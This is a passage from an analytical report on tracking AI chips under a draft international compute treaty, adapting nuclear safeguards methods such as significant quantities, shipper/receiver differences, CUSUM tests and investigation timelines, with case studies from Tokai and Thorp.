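| 10^25 | 17,000 | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10^26 | 170,000 | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 830,000 | 190,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |

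Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10^26 operations, and today's are presumably larger. A diverter would need at least 64,000 H100-equivalents to match one within 90 days. Hiding a diversion of that size would take hundreds of small thefts or a government's help. If an agreement aimed only to prevent secret runs at the present frontier, its significant quantity could be in the thousands.

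Under the draft treaty, the significant quantity would have to be much smaller. If an annual stocktaking were the only way to notice missing chips, a diverter with 32 H100s could finish a prohibited run before the next one. If the inspectorate could count on finding missing chips within 90 days, the diverter would need 130 H100s, so faster detection would allow a larger significant quantity.

A simpler threshold would be 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which the draft requires states to declare a cluster. A diverter who secretly kept more than that together would be breaking the agreement, whatever the chips were computing. A lower threshold would achieve less than it seems to, because the draft leaves smaller sets of chips outside the register, so someone who wanted ten chips could buy them openly.

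But those unregistered chips also weaken the case for setting the significant quantity at 16. Someone who lawfully owned 15 undeclared H100s would need only two diverted ones to exceed the threshold. The inspectorate can't make the significant quantity small enough to rule this out, so it would need other ways of finding people who combine small sets of chips.

If a newer chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, seven of them exceed the threshold and a rack of 72 counts as 180 H100-equivalents. A rule that counted only chips would treat the loss of seven new chips the same as the loss of seven old ones. The inspectorate should therefore use the number of missing chips to judge whether an honest error is plausible, and their computing power to judge how much the loss matters.

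The significant quantity might also have to change over time. Better training methods let developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so 16 H100s could become more dangerous after several years. But most AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a diverter who needed two years to complete a training run would use up much of the chips' working life.

The number of chips needed for training may not be the right basis for setting a significant quantity. Someone who stole a finished model would only have to run it, and one server with eight chips can run a large language model. Eight chips wouldn't support many copies, but if the main concern were the use of stolen models, an agreement might need a significant quantity below 16.

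The investigation threshold should be well below the significant quantity. The NRC's strictest minimum mass is 50 g, or 1/160 of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg for plutonium, and its 200 g limit is 1/40. If the significant quantity for chips were 16 H100s, 1/40 of it would be less than half a chip, and if it were 130, about three chips. Applying the nuclear proportions to chips would therefore leave the inspectorate little or no room to ignore small losses.

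### How quickly a discrepancy needs an answer

The time available for an investigation depends on how soon someone could use the missing material. The IAEA estimates the "conversion time", how long it would take to turn material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
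| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume the state has already built and tested all the facilities it needs. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. The IAEA uses conversion times to decide how quickly its inspectors need to detect a diversion, so they check material more often if it can be converted quickly.

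A diverted AI chip needs no conversion and works once someone has installed it. By the IAEA's logic, an inspectorate should assume that a diverter has a secret data centre ready, with power, cooling and network equipment, in which case installation might take days or even hours. That assumption is more demanding for 1,600 H100s, which would need roughly 2 megawatts, than for 16.

However, a diverter would still need about two years to reach the draft treaty's limit with 16 H100s, but only a week with 1,600. An investigation that starts late might still finish in time to stop the run if 16 chips are missing, but probably not if 1,600 are. The threshold is sharper for a nuclear inspectorate, since half a significant quantity of plutonium may not be enough for a bomb, however long someone waits.

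This suggests that the seven-day deadlines in the matching procedure are too generous for large shipments. Suppose a shipment should take five days and thieves steal all of it on the first day. The inspectorate would not classify the chips as missing until day 12, seven days after the expected arrival. By then, about 970 H100s could have reached the limit, ignoring installation time. For shipments of more than a few hundred H100-equivalents, the inspectorate could ask for daily confirmation of the crates' location and start inquiries the day after a missed arrival.

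A diverter could also combine stolen chips with others it already had. The inspectorate won't know how many others there are, so it should treat the time the stolen chips alone would need as an upper limit and aim to finish its investigation well before then.

### A tiered rule

The inspectorate could keep every unmatched identity open but make its response depend on the number of chips and their computing power. The rule below is illustrative and assumes a significant quantity of 16 H100-equivalents:

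| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Any unmatched identity | The sender checks its records and the receiver reads the chips again |
| Explanation | One chip is still missing after the second reading | The two states' authorities look for the cause, and the inspectorate investigates one case in 20, chosen at random |
| Investigation | Two or more chips are still missing, one identity has appeared at two sites, or a chip's model has changed | The inspectorate investigates |
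| Urgent investigation | The missing chips add up to 16 H100-equivalents or more | The inspectorate investigates without waiting for a second reading |

If five chips are missing from a shipment and the receiver finds four of them, the entry for the fifth stays open. This avoids the problem in the OPCW's example, where an explanation for 20 tonnes was treated as resolving the other 15 too.

Some discrepancies, such as a changed chip model, justify an investigation even if they occur only once. An honest technician can easily mistype a serial number, but can't accidentally make two distant sites receive valid signatures from the same chip. Such discrepancies could still have innocent causes, such as a mistake by the manufacturer, but the inspectorate would want to know about a mistake that serious.

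The workload looks manageable if second readings clear nine honest errors out of ten. Among 10,000 honest shipments a year, about 905 would still have exactly one missing chip and 47 would have two or more. The inspectorate would investigate those 47 and about 45 of the single cases. That makes 92 investigations a year, compared with 6,321 if it skipped second readings and investigated every shipment with a missing chip. Clusters and misplaced crates would add to the total, though a few phone calls may be enough to find a crate.

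The random checks make the threshold harder to exploit by giving each theft a 5% chance of bringing in the inspectorate. Without them, a diverter who took one chip from each shipment would only have to satisfy the two states' authorities, one of which might be helping the diverter. The inspectorate would also have to add up single-chip losses over time, as the eCFR requires US sites to do with shipper/receiver differences over six months.

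An inspectorate could keep its thresholds secret, but states would probably resist, because a state under investigation would want to know that the inspectorate had applied the same rule to other states. Publishing the thresholds and keeping only the random selection secret seems like a better compromise.

The earlier shipment of 1,152 chips shows why the pattern of losses matters as well as the number. Three chips were missing and two unexpected ones had taken their places, all in the same server. At an honest error rate of 0.1%, about 11% of shipments that size would have at least three missing chips, so the number alone isn't very suspicious. But if the three errors were independent, the chance that all of them would fall in one server of eight is:

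(7 / 1,151) × (6 / 1,150) ≈ 0.00003

That is about 1 in 30,000, so three separate typing mistakes are a poor explanation. Something probably happened to that server, such as an unrecorded repair or a theft. A second reading wouldn't find the three missing chips, so the case would go to the inspectorate, which would know which server to examine first.

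## Small losses across many shipments

A thief can stay below the alarm limit for a single shipment by taking very little each time and stealing often. The IAEA's glossary calls this protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period, whereas in an abrupt diversion someone takes a significant quantity in a single action. According to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, the agency aims to detect the diversion of unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium within one month if it is abrupt, or within one year of its start if it is protracted.

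### One chip from every shipment

Suppose a factory sends a data centre 200 shipments a year, each with 1,000 chips. As in the previous section, honest mistakes leave an average of one chip per shipment missing, and the inspectorate investigates when four or more are missing from a shipment. Someone who handles the crates steals one chip from every shipment.

A shipment now triggers an investigation only if it also has at least three honest mistakes, which happens about 8% of the time. That makes about 16 investigations a year instead of the usual four. But each would probably turn up three misread serial numbers and one missing chip, and a single missing chip doesn't look like a diversion.

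The thefts are much easier to detect in the total for the year. Honest mistakes alone should leave about 200 chips missing, and the thefts raise this to 400. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation of the total from honest mistakes is √200, or about 14. The actual total is therefore about 14 standard deviations above the expected 200, which is far too many to be explained by chance.

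But a year is a long time to wait for that answer. If the significant quantity is 16 H100s, the thief reaches it with the sixteenth shipment, after about a month. A thief who used each H100 as soon as it arrived would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about seven months, with roughly 110 chips.

### If the honest error rate is uncertain

The figure of 14 standard deviations depends on the inspectorate knowing that honest mistakes average one per shipment. If the true average were two, an honest site would also report 400 missing chips.

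To see how much this matters, write the number of missing chips in shipment i as:

X<sub>i</sub> = λ + b + r<sub>i</sub> + L

Here λ is the inspectorate's estimate of the honest average, b is the error in that estimate, r<sub>i</sub> is the random variation from one shipment to the next, and L is the number of chips stolen from each shipment. Adding up n shipments gives:

T = nλ + nb + (r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>) + nL

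Like the random errors in repeated measurements, the random terms partly cancel out. If they are independent, their variances add up to nσ<sub>r</sub>², so their standard deviation grows only as √n. The error b is the same in every shipment and never cancels. It contributes nb to the total, so its standard deviation grows as n. Together they give:

σ<sub>T</sub> = √(nσ<sub>r</sub>² + n²σ<sub>b</sub>²)

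Suppose the inspectorate knows the honest rate only to within half its value, so that σ<sub>b</sub> is 0.5. The random variance σ<sub>r</sub>² is 1. For 200 shipments:

σ<sub>T</sub> = √(200 + 100²) ≈ 101

The 200 stolen chips are now only about two standard deviations. More shipments would hardly help, because the theft and the error in the estimate grow at the same rate:

| Shipments | Chips stolen | Signal if the rate is known | Signal if the rate is uncertain by half |
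|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 standard deviations | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 200 | 14.1 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 2.00 |

However long the theft continues, the signal can't exceed L/σ<sub>b</sub>, which is 2 here. If the inspectorate accepts a false alarm probability of 5%, its chance of detecting the theft is:

Detection probability = Φ(z − 1.645)

where z is the signal in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A signal of two standard deviations gives a detection probability of about 63%. For 95%, the inspectorate needs about 3.3.

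An inspectorate could detect small losses across many shipments if it knew the rate of honest mistakes to within about 30%. A dozen supervised trial shipments would usually contain enough mistakes to estimate the rate that closely. The harder problem is probably that staff work more carefully when inspectors are watching, so the trials would underestimate the rate and honest sites would keep setting off alarms.

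Nuclear accountants have the same problem with their instruments. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) models a plant that separates plutonium from 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Over 300 working days, the plant receives 900 batches, each containing 16.73 kg of plutonium. Each measurement has a 1% random error and a 1% systematic error. Over the 300 days, the random errors add up to about 5 kg and the systematic errors to about 151 kg.

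With all other measurements included, the standard deviation of the plant's total is about 154 kg, or 19 significant quantities. In the same model, it falls to 20.8 kg if the operators recalibrate their instruments every five working days. Each recalibration replaces the old systematic error with a new one, which is as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors start to cancel.

An inspectorate for chips could do something similar by making a new estimate of the honest rate for each batch of ten shipments. Even if each estimate were uncertain by half, σ<sub>T</sub> would fall from 101 to about 26, and the theft would amount to more than seven standard deviations. This works only if the errors in the estimates are independent. If staff always behave better during trials, every estimate will be too low, and repeating the trials won't help.

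### A running test

The IAEA's *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes* advises nuclear sites to calculate cumulative shipper/receiver differences and look for trends that could indicate systematic errors or slow thefts. The simplest way is to keep a running total of the differences and compare it with the expected figure after every shipment. But if a site has unusually low losses for a few months, its total falls below the expected figure, and a thief could then take chips for some time before the total looked high.

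A common solution is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use for quality control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* gives the formula as:

P<sub>i</sub> = max(P<sub>i−1</sub> + y<sub>i</sub> − k, 0)

For chips, y<sub>i</sub> could be the number missing from shipment i minus the honest average. The allowance k stops the score from rising during ordinary variation, and an alarm occurs when the score passes a limit h. Sandia's rule of thumb is to set k at half the loss that the test should detect, measured in standard deviations. To detect a theft of one chip per shipment, k would be 0.5. The test then works like this:

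1. Start with a score of zero.
2. After each shipment, add the number of missing chips and subtract 1.5 (the honest average of 1 plus the allowance of 0.5).
3. If the score is negative, set it to zero.
4. Investigate if the score is above h. Otherwise, wait for the next shipment and go back to step 2.

In this invented run of ten shipments, the thefts begin with the fifth:

| Shipment | Missing chips | Change | Score |
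|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 3 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2 | +0.5 | 4.0 |

None of these shipments has four missing chips, so a limit for single shipments would not flag any of them. The score still climbs because the thefts raise the average to two missing chips per shipment and the test subtracts only 1.5. Without thefts, the score would keep falling back to zero.

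With the alarm threshold h set to 11, the chance of a false alarm in a year of 200 honest shipments is below 5%. If a thief takes one chip from each shipment, the score rises by an average of 0.5 each time, so the alarm comes after about 22 shipments, or 40 days. By then the thief has 22 chips, which is more than the significant quantity of 16, but could have done only about 4% of the computing needed to reach the draft treaty's limit. Lowering h to 8 would trigger the alarm at around the sixteenth chip on average, but would cause roughly ten times as many false alarms.

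A small k is better for detecting slow losses, and a larger k is better for abrupt ones. Sandia notes that operators may run two tests on the same data, one for each kind of loss. A chip inspectorate could do the same with almost no extra work, but it would have to set the limits so that the two tests together didn't produce too many false alarms.

Page's test doesn't solve the problem of not knowing the rate of honest mistakes. If a site's staff became careless and their average rose to two mistakes per shipment, the score would climb just as it does with theft. An inspector would probably want to visit that site anyway, but the high score wouldn't prove diversion.

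### Detecting the total or detecting early

Avenhaus and Jaech showed in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* that more frequent checks can reduce the chance of detection. Avenhaus and colleagues set out the argument using the case of an inspector who divides a year into n periods and closes a separate material balance for each.

The inspector wants the highest possible chance of detecting a total loss M and accepts only a fixed chance of a false alarm over the whole year. The diverter knows this and spreads the loss over the periods in whatever way is hardest to detect. Against that diverter, the inspector does best to add up all n balances and test only the sum, which is the same as ignoring the stocktakings in between.

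Each extra test uses part of the year's allowance for false alarms, so the inspector has to make every test less sensitive. A diverter who spreads the loss evenly leaves only a small discrepancy in each period. Adding up the discrepancies over the year captures the whole loss. It also cancels errors in the intermediate stocktakings, because the closing count for one period is the opening count for the next.

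In one of their numerical examples, the inspector has two periods and 19.89 kg of plutonium goes missing:

| Test | Half lost in each period | All lost in the second period |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sum of both balances, at the end | 95% | 95% |
| Running total, after each period | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| Each balance separately, adjusted for correlation | 88% | 99.9% |

Testing the balances separately is better at detecting a sudden loss but worse at detecting one spread evenly over time. Checking the running total halfway has only a small drawback in this example, although its size depends on the number of periods and the kinds of error.

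Testing the year's total gives the best guaranteed chance of detecting a diversion, but only at the end of the year, when the diverter may already have used the chips. An inspectorate therefore can't simply wait for the year-end test. More frequent tests can't improve on that guaranteed chance, but they are still worth running because they can detect a diversion sooner.

That limit can be severe, as the modelled plutonium plant shows. Avenhaus and colleagues tried nine patterns of loss over 60 periods. When 50 kg disappeared, a cumulative sum test on the raw balances detected the loss only 9.4% of the time. They then adjusted each balance for what the earlier ones had predicted, which removed much of the persistent measurement error. With this adjustment, the same kind of test detected the loss between 94.5% and 99.9% of the time.

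All nine patterns included some periods without a loss, so the test could look for a change between periods. A constant loss looks the same as a constant instrument error. If the plant lost almost the same amount in every period, the earlier formula shows that no test with a 5% false alarm probability could detect the 50 kg loss more than about 9% of the time, because 50 kg is a third of the 154 kg standard deviation.

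A chip thief who starts on the first day of the agreement may therefore be the most dangerous, because the site's records would never show its error rate without theft. The inspectorate would have to estimate that rate from supervised trials and comparisons with other sites.

A thief who starts in July splits the loss between two annual totals, which makes it harder to detect. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, examined a run of twelve consecutive losses that a cumulative total should detect 95% of the time if inspectors know when the losses begin, but only 75% of the time if they don't. Page's test detects 79%, and a scan test, which searches the sequence for a suspicious stretch, detects 94%. After every shipment, an inspectorate could recalculate the total for the latest twelve months to get some of this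 benefit.

A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, shows that tracking shipper/receiver differences can reveal a loss, but sometimes slowly. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, cites the leak as evidence that long-term monitoring of these differences works, but Kuperman and colleagues are less convinced. A pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the plant's safeguards department noticed a problem before the safety detectors registered it. However, the department noticed the unusual difference only about eight months after the leak began, and workers took another month to find the leak. The plutonium was still inside the plant, but a thief would have had those eight months to move it elsewhere.

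### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

A slow discrepancy can also have an innocent explanation that everyone believes without being able to confirm it. This happened at a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. Powder stuck to the inside of its glove boxes, sealed chambers where technicians handle the material through built-in gloves. Accountants call such material hold-up. The plant's records included it, but the operator couldn't remove and weigh it at stocktaking.

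The build-up began soon after the plant started operating in October 1988. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, designers had expected about 1.5 kg to stick in each of the 17 glove boxes. An inspection in 1990 found about 20 kg in total. By 1994 the total was nearly 70 kg, and three boxes alone held about 43 kg. Staff cleaned the boxes twice a year, but powder built up faster than they removed it.

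The operator, PNC, had worked with the US laboratory at Los Alamos on a system to measure the powder without opening the boxes. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, puts the uncertainty of those measurements at about 15%. On 69 kg, that is around 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the boxes, the measurements couldn't rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and measure the powder directly, but PNC resisted.

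The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in May 1994. Japanese officials replied that the plutonium was not missing. The IAEA agreed in a statement on 25 May, which the British government passed on to Parliament (Hansard, 1994). Even the Japanese nuclear critic Jinzaburo Takagi doubted that the plutonium had been diverted, though he thought other countries might suspect it had been.

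PNC then shut the plant down, removed the powder and replaced old glove boxes, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg, so the explanation seems to have been mostly right. But for years, nobody could have told whether all 69 kg was stuck powder or whether 60 kg was stuck and 9 kg had been stolen.

The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a similar problem with what it received. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimates for the spent fuel it had received since 1977. This cumulative shipper/receiver difference was almost 3% of all the plutonium it had processed. A few months later, the government divided most of it among three causes, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported:

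| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---:|
| Mixed with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The government said the IAEA had endorsed its findings. Lyman questions how anyone could derive such precise figures when plutonium in waste and fuel tubes is so hard to measure. The three causes are all plausible, and nothing suggests a theft. But the largest entry depends on some of the hardest material to measure, and the remaining 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities.

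### Why slow losses of chips end up in write-offs

Unlike powder, chips leave no residue, and the entry for a missing chip stays open until someone finds the chip or records an accepted reason for its absence.

This largely answers the objection about uncertain error rates. If second readings clear nine out of ten honest mistakes, as assumed earlier, 20 of the 200 in the example would remain at the end of the year. The 200 stolen chips would also remain, because nobody can get a fresh attestation record from a chip that isn't there. The inspectorate would have 220 open entries where it expected 20. Even if it knew the expected figure only to within half, the standard deviation would be:

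√(20 + 10²) ≈ 11

The second reading would raise the excess from two standard deviations to about 18. It also helps against a receiver that corrects its staff's honest mistakes and steals one chip per shipment in their place. That receiver's first lists would show the usual 200 missing chips, but second readings would clear almost none of them.

A patient diverter therefore has to get the entries closed. The easiest method may be to avoid a shipping discrepancy. A dishonest data centre could read all 1,000 chips, report them all as received and pass every check. A few months later, it could report one as burnt out and scrapped. The shipper's and receiver's lists would match, and the loss would appear only in the data centre's own account, as a write-off. The nuclear equivalent is to overstate how much material went to waste, which the IAEA's glossary lists among the ways to conceal a diversion.

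Diverted chips can be hidden among write-offs because honest operators write off so many. An operator with 100,000 H100s that normally scraps 2% a year would write off 2,000, and a diverter who took 200 more and reported them as scrapped would raise the figure to 2,200. If the inspectorate knew the normal failure rate exactly, the excess would be about 4.5 standard deviations. If it knew the rate only to within a tenth of its value, the standard deviation would be about 205 chips, and the excess would be only about one standard deviation.

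The honest write-offs alone would equal 125 significant quantities of 16 H100s each. The modelled plutonium plant had a standard deviation of 19 significant quantities, and critics regard figures of that size as a serious weakness. Chip accounts can show exactly which chips moved and which are missing, but this is much less useful if write-offs are easy to get. The draft treaty's requirement for certified destruction would help, but the inspectorate would also need to monitor total write-offs in case someone found a way to meet the requirement repeatedly.

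### Which totals to keep

A single grand total shows that too many chips are disappearing, but not where. The inspectorate should also break down missing and written-off chips in several ways, because different thieves would leave different patterns:

| Total | Pattern worth examining | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| By sender | Chips from one factory go missing whoever carries or receives them | Careless packing lists |
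| By receiver | One data centre reports more missing chips than others with the same suppliers | Poor scanning equipment |
| By carrier | Losses follow one haulier between different sites | Crates that often go to the wrong depot |
| By chip model | The newest chips disappear more often than older ones in the same shipments | A new label that scanners misread |
| By write-off reason | One reason grows faster than the stock of chips | A faulty production batch |

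Suppose one carrier handles 40 of the 200 shipments and its driver steals one chip from each. The total for all shipments rises from 200 to 240, an increase of less than three standard deviations even if the honest rate is known. The carrier's own total doubles from 40 to 80, an increase of more than six standard deviations.

Comparing carriers also helps when the inspectorate doesn't know the honest rate. The other carriers' 160 shipments would be missing about 160 chips, which would give an estimate of one per shipment. The first carrier's excess would still be nearly six standard deviations after allowing for random variation in both groups. Any error that affected all carriers equally, such as a bad guess about how often people misread labels, would cancel out in the comparison.

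Comparing carriers fails if somebody steals from every carrier's shipments, for example at the factory where they all collect their crates. The totals by sender might then reveal the theft. If a state controlled all its factories, carriers and data centres, it could spread the losses evenly across them, and the inspectorate would have to compare that state's totals with those of other states. The inspectorate also still needs the grand total, because the reasoning behind Avenhaus and Jaech's result applies to losses spread over many places as well as over many months.

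Testing more totals produces more false alarms. If the inspectorate tested 100 totals, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would expect five false alarms even if everyone were honest. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, it would have to raise the limit for each total from about 1.6 to 3.3 standard deviations, assuming the totals were independent. Avenhaus and colleagues make the same point about running many statistical tests at once. A sensible compromise would be to use unusual totals to guide routine inspections and reserve formal investigations for larger excesses.

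Each total should be given in H100-equivalents as well as number of chips. Write-offs also need a separate total for each reason, with definitions that all states share. Otherwise an operator could move losses from "scrapped" to "lost in repair" whenever the first figure drew attention. A large "other" category would also obscure the reasons for losses.

The inspectorate should record the reason when it closes each case. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, a public breakdown of the shortfall came about 25 years after the plant opened, when some of the material was already in solid waste. The inspectorate should also keep the identities of written-off chips permanently. If a supposedly scrapped chip later signs a challenge, the inspectorate can re-examine other chips that the operator wrote off for the same reason.

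## Investigating a discrepancy and closing the case

When the comparison leaves a chip unmatched, someone has to find out what happened to it and someone has to decide when to stop looking. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015) gives nuclear operators non-binding guidance on both. Its term "irregularity" covers signs that someone may have taken material and anything that prevents an operator from concluding that nobody did. A broken seal is therefore an irregularity even if nothing turns out to be missing, and so is an item found without a record.

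The IAEA wrote the guide mainly to address dishonest insiders, so the guide leaves most of the work to the operator and the national authority. A chip inspectorate would also have to allow for the possibility that the national authority was helping the diverter, so the inspectorate would need to do some of the steps itself.

### From alarm to site visit

The IAEA leaves time limits to each state's authority, so the limits below are illustrative. Day 0 is the day the comparison first shows the unmatched identity. A case is urgent if the missing chips total 16 H100-equivalents or more.

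| Step | Owner | Ordinary case | Urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside the server, crate and seals | Receiver | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Check for clerical error | Sender and receiver, separately | Day 1 | Day 0 |
| Read the chips again | Receiver | Day 2 | Day 1 |
| Compare carrier and customs records | The two states' authorities | Day 5 | Day 2 |
| Examine the seals | Inspectorate | Day 7 | Day 2 |
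| Search the stock at both ends | Sender and receiver | Day 7 | Day 2 |
| Supply proof of damage or destruction | Whoever claims it | Day 10 | Day 3 |
| Visit one or both sites | Inspectorate | Day 14 | Day 3 |
| Report and decide | Inspectorate | Day 30 | Day 7 |

In the earlier shipment of 1,152 chips, one server arrived with three listed chips missing, two unlisted chips and an empty slot. The data centre takes that server out of use and keeps its packaging. The IAEA recommends isolating disputed items and not processing or shipping them until the discrepancy is resolved. Here, that leaves one of the 144 servers idle.

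Both sites then check their paperwork. The data centre looks for serial numbers that someone typed by hand, and the factory looks for repairs made after it signed the list. In the second reading, the data centre challenges the server's chips with new nonces from the inspectorate and gets the same result as before.

Carrier and customs records are better at showing where a crate went than what was in it. They might reveal an unexplained stop or a change of lorry. Removing a whole server would probably make a crate noticeably lighter, but removing a chip might not. The authorities should get these records directly from the carrier and customs, because the shipper or receiver could have altered its own copies.

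According to the IAEA, an undamaged seal means that the contents are most likely intact, if the seal was applied properly. A damaged seal shows only that someone may have opened the container. The agency also advises against easily copied seals, such as lead or wax. In this example, the seals are undamaged and have the right numbers. That makes theft in transit unlikely, so the chips probably disappeared before the factory sealed the crate or after the data centre opened it.

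The data centre can challenge its running chips electronically, but someone has to search the parts store by hand. Suppose the factory finds two of the missing chips in a cage for faulty parts, next to a repair order. A technician had removed three chips after signing the list and had only two spares. The third chip isn't in the cage. The factory thinks someone threw it away, but its only evidence is a scrap dealer's receipt for 40 kg of mixed electronics.

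Inspectors then visit the factory, examine the two recovered chips, which are too damaged to sign a challenge, and interview the technician. The IAEA recommends that investigators consider whether someone created an irregularity on purpose to hide a theft. A thief could have put two broken chips in the cage, written the repair order afterwards and kept the third chip. Inspectors would therefore check whether the repair order existed before the alarm. This should be easy if the factory's system keeps an unalterable log of every change, as the IAEA also recommends.

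If the visit doesn't settle the matter, the inspectorate can ask for an emergency stocktaking of the whole site. The agency also suggests limiting the movement of material and people in the affected area during a serious investigation. A factory could stop shipping chips for a few days fairly cheaply. Stopping computing at a data centre would cost far more and would rarely help to find a missing chip.

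Thirty days is acceptable in an ordinary case because fewer than 16 H100s would take years to reach the draft treaty's training limit. In an urgent case, seven days would be enough to finish before a diverter with fewer than about 1,700 H100s reached the limit, if training started at the alarm. But the diverter may already have had the chips for a week or more when the alarm is raised. For a very large loss, the inspectorate should ask states to look for the chips before it issues its final report.

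### How Thorp's staff responded to the figures

The leak at Thorp, the British reprocessing plant, illustrates the difference between detecting a discrepancy and responding to it. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) explains that staff calculated from reactor records how much uranium and plutonium the spent fuel should contain. They then measured the amounts after dissolving the fuel. The plant processed fuel in campaigns, typically for one customer at a time, and the leak affected three campaigns.

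Nuclear Engineering International gave the following dates and figures in its account of the operator's own board of inquiry:

| Date | Shipper/receiver difference | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Campaign A: 0.59%, just outside the normal ±0.45% | Work continued |
| 17 March 2005 | Campaign B: 3% | An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff suspected a calculation error and work continued |
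| 22 March | Campaign A still unusual on a recheck; early figures for campaign C showed no significant loss | Safeguards staff met and sped up the final calculations for A and C |
| 13–14 April | Final figures: 3.9% for A and 9% for C | On 15 April, someone requested a camera inspection for that weekend |
| 18 April | About 19 tonnes of uranium missing in total | Managers had put off the inspection |
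| 19 April | – | The plant shut down and the camera inspection took place |
| 20 April | – | Staff found the liquid |

The pipe probably began to leak in July 2004, and the leak became much worse on 15 January 2005. The accounts gave the first clear warning 61 days later. Thorp's accounting system made part of this delay unavoidable, because campaign B didn't end until 29 January. Livens and Bodel note in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the figures could take more than a month to produce after a campaign ended.

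It then took another 33 days to shut the plant down, and the delay had little to do with measurement. According to the board, all the staff it interviewed had believed that such a large loss couldn't be a leak and had to be a paperwork error. They tested this by checking the calculations, which was reasonable at first, but they could also have looked for evidence in the cell where the liquid would collect.

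Samples had already shown evidence of the leak. One taken from the bottom of the cell on 28 August 2004 contained 50.1 grams of uranium per litre, where there should have been almost none. A computer link was down, so someone faxed the result for manual entry, and nobody entered it until around the time staff discovered the leak. Samples from another part of the cell contained uranium in November and February, and the board found no evidence that anyone had acted on them. Livens and Bodel add that the teams were confused about which of them was responsible for monitoring the samples.

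Early figures also misled staff, who thought the problem was limited to campaign B because campaign C looked normal. C's final difference was the largest of the three. The figure for campaign A rose from 0.59% to 3.9%, and the published account doesn't explain why.

Operational managers didn't know about the concern until three campaigns had shown large differences. Even then, those responsible for the camera inspection didn't know why it was urgent. They thought it was unreasonable to expect the weekend shift to do all the work, so they postponed the inspection. A report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quoted by Bellona (2024), described "an absence of a questioning attitude" even where the accounts showed signs of trouble.

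In the staff's defence, the accounts existed to support non-proliferation commitments, not to detect leaks. But a 3% difference should have been at least as worrying for non-proliferation. Livens and Bodel put the leaked material at 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues give 190 kg of plutonium, but even the lower figure is 20 significant quantities.

The sequence of steps for chips could cause the same problem, since it also begins with a search for clerical errors. Each step should therefore start on time even if the previous one is unfinished. The factory can keep checking its paperwork on day 7, but by then somebody should also be searching its shelves. Alarms should go directly to someone who can stop shipments, and anyone who orders a search should tell the people doing it why.

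### Corrections, adjustments and write-offs

An investigation can lead to three kinds of entry in the accounts:

| Entry | Meaning | Evidence it should need | Closes the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A record was wrong and the inspectorate knows where the chip is | A new attestation record or an inspector's reading, and an explanation of the mistake | Yes |
| Adjustment | The two records disagree, so the receiver changes its total to match what it found | The receiver's own signed reading | No |
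| Write-off | The entry leaves the active accounts for an accepted reason | Proof of that reason for this particular identity | Yes, but the inspectorate can reopen it |

An adjustment needs the least evidence because it only changes the receiver's account to match the receiver's own count. A write-off needs the most because people usually stop looking for the chip afterwards.

In the example, the receiver had already made five adjustments. If the inspectorate accepts the repair order, the factory corrects its shipping list from 1,152 chips to 1,151 by removing the three chips that never left and adding the two spares. The receiver can then cancel its adjustments with five opposite entries, and the two lists match.

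The third chip is still missing. The correction moves it from the transit account back to the factory's account, where it counts as material unaccounted for. The factory has to find the chip or justify a write-off, but an inspectorate that looked only at shipments might think it had solved the case.

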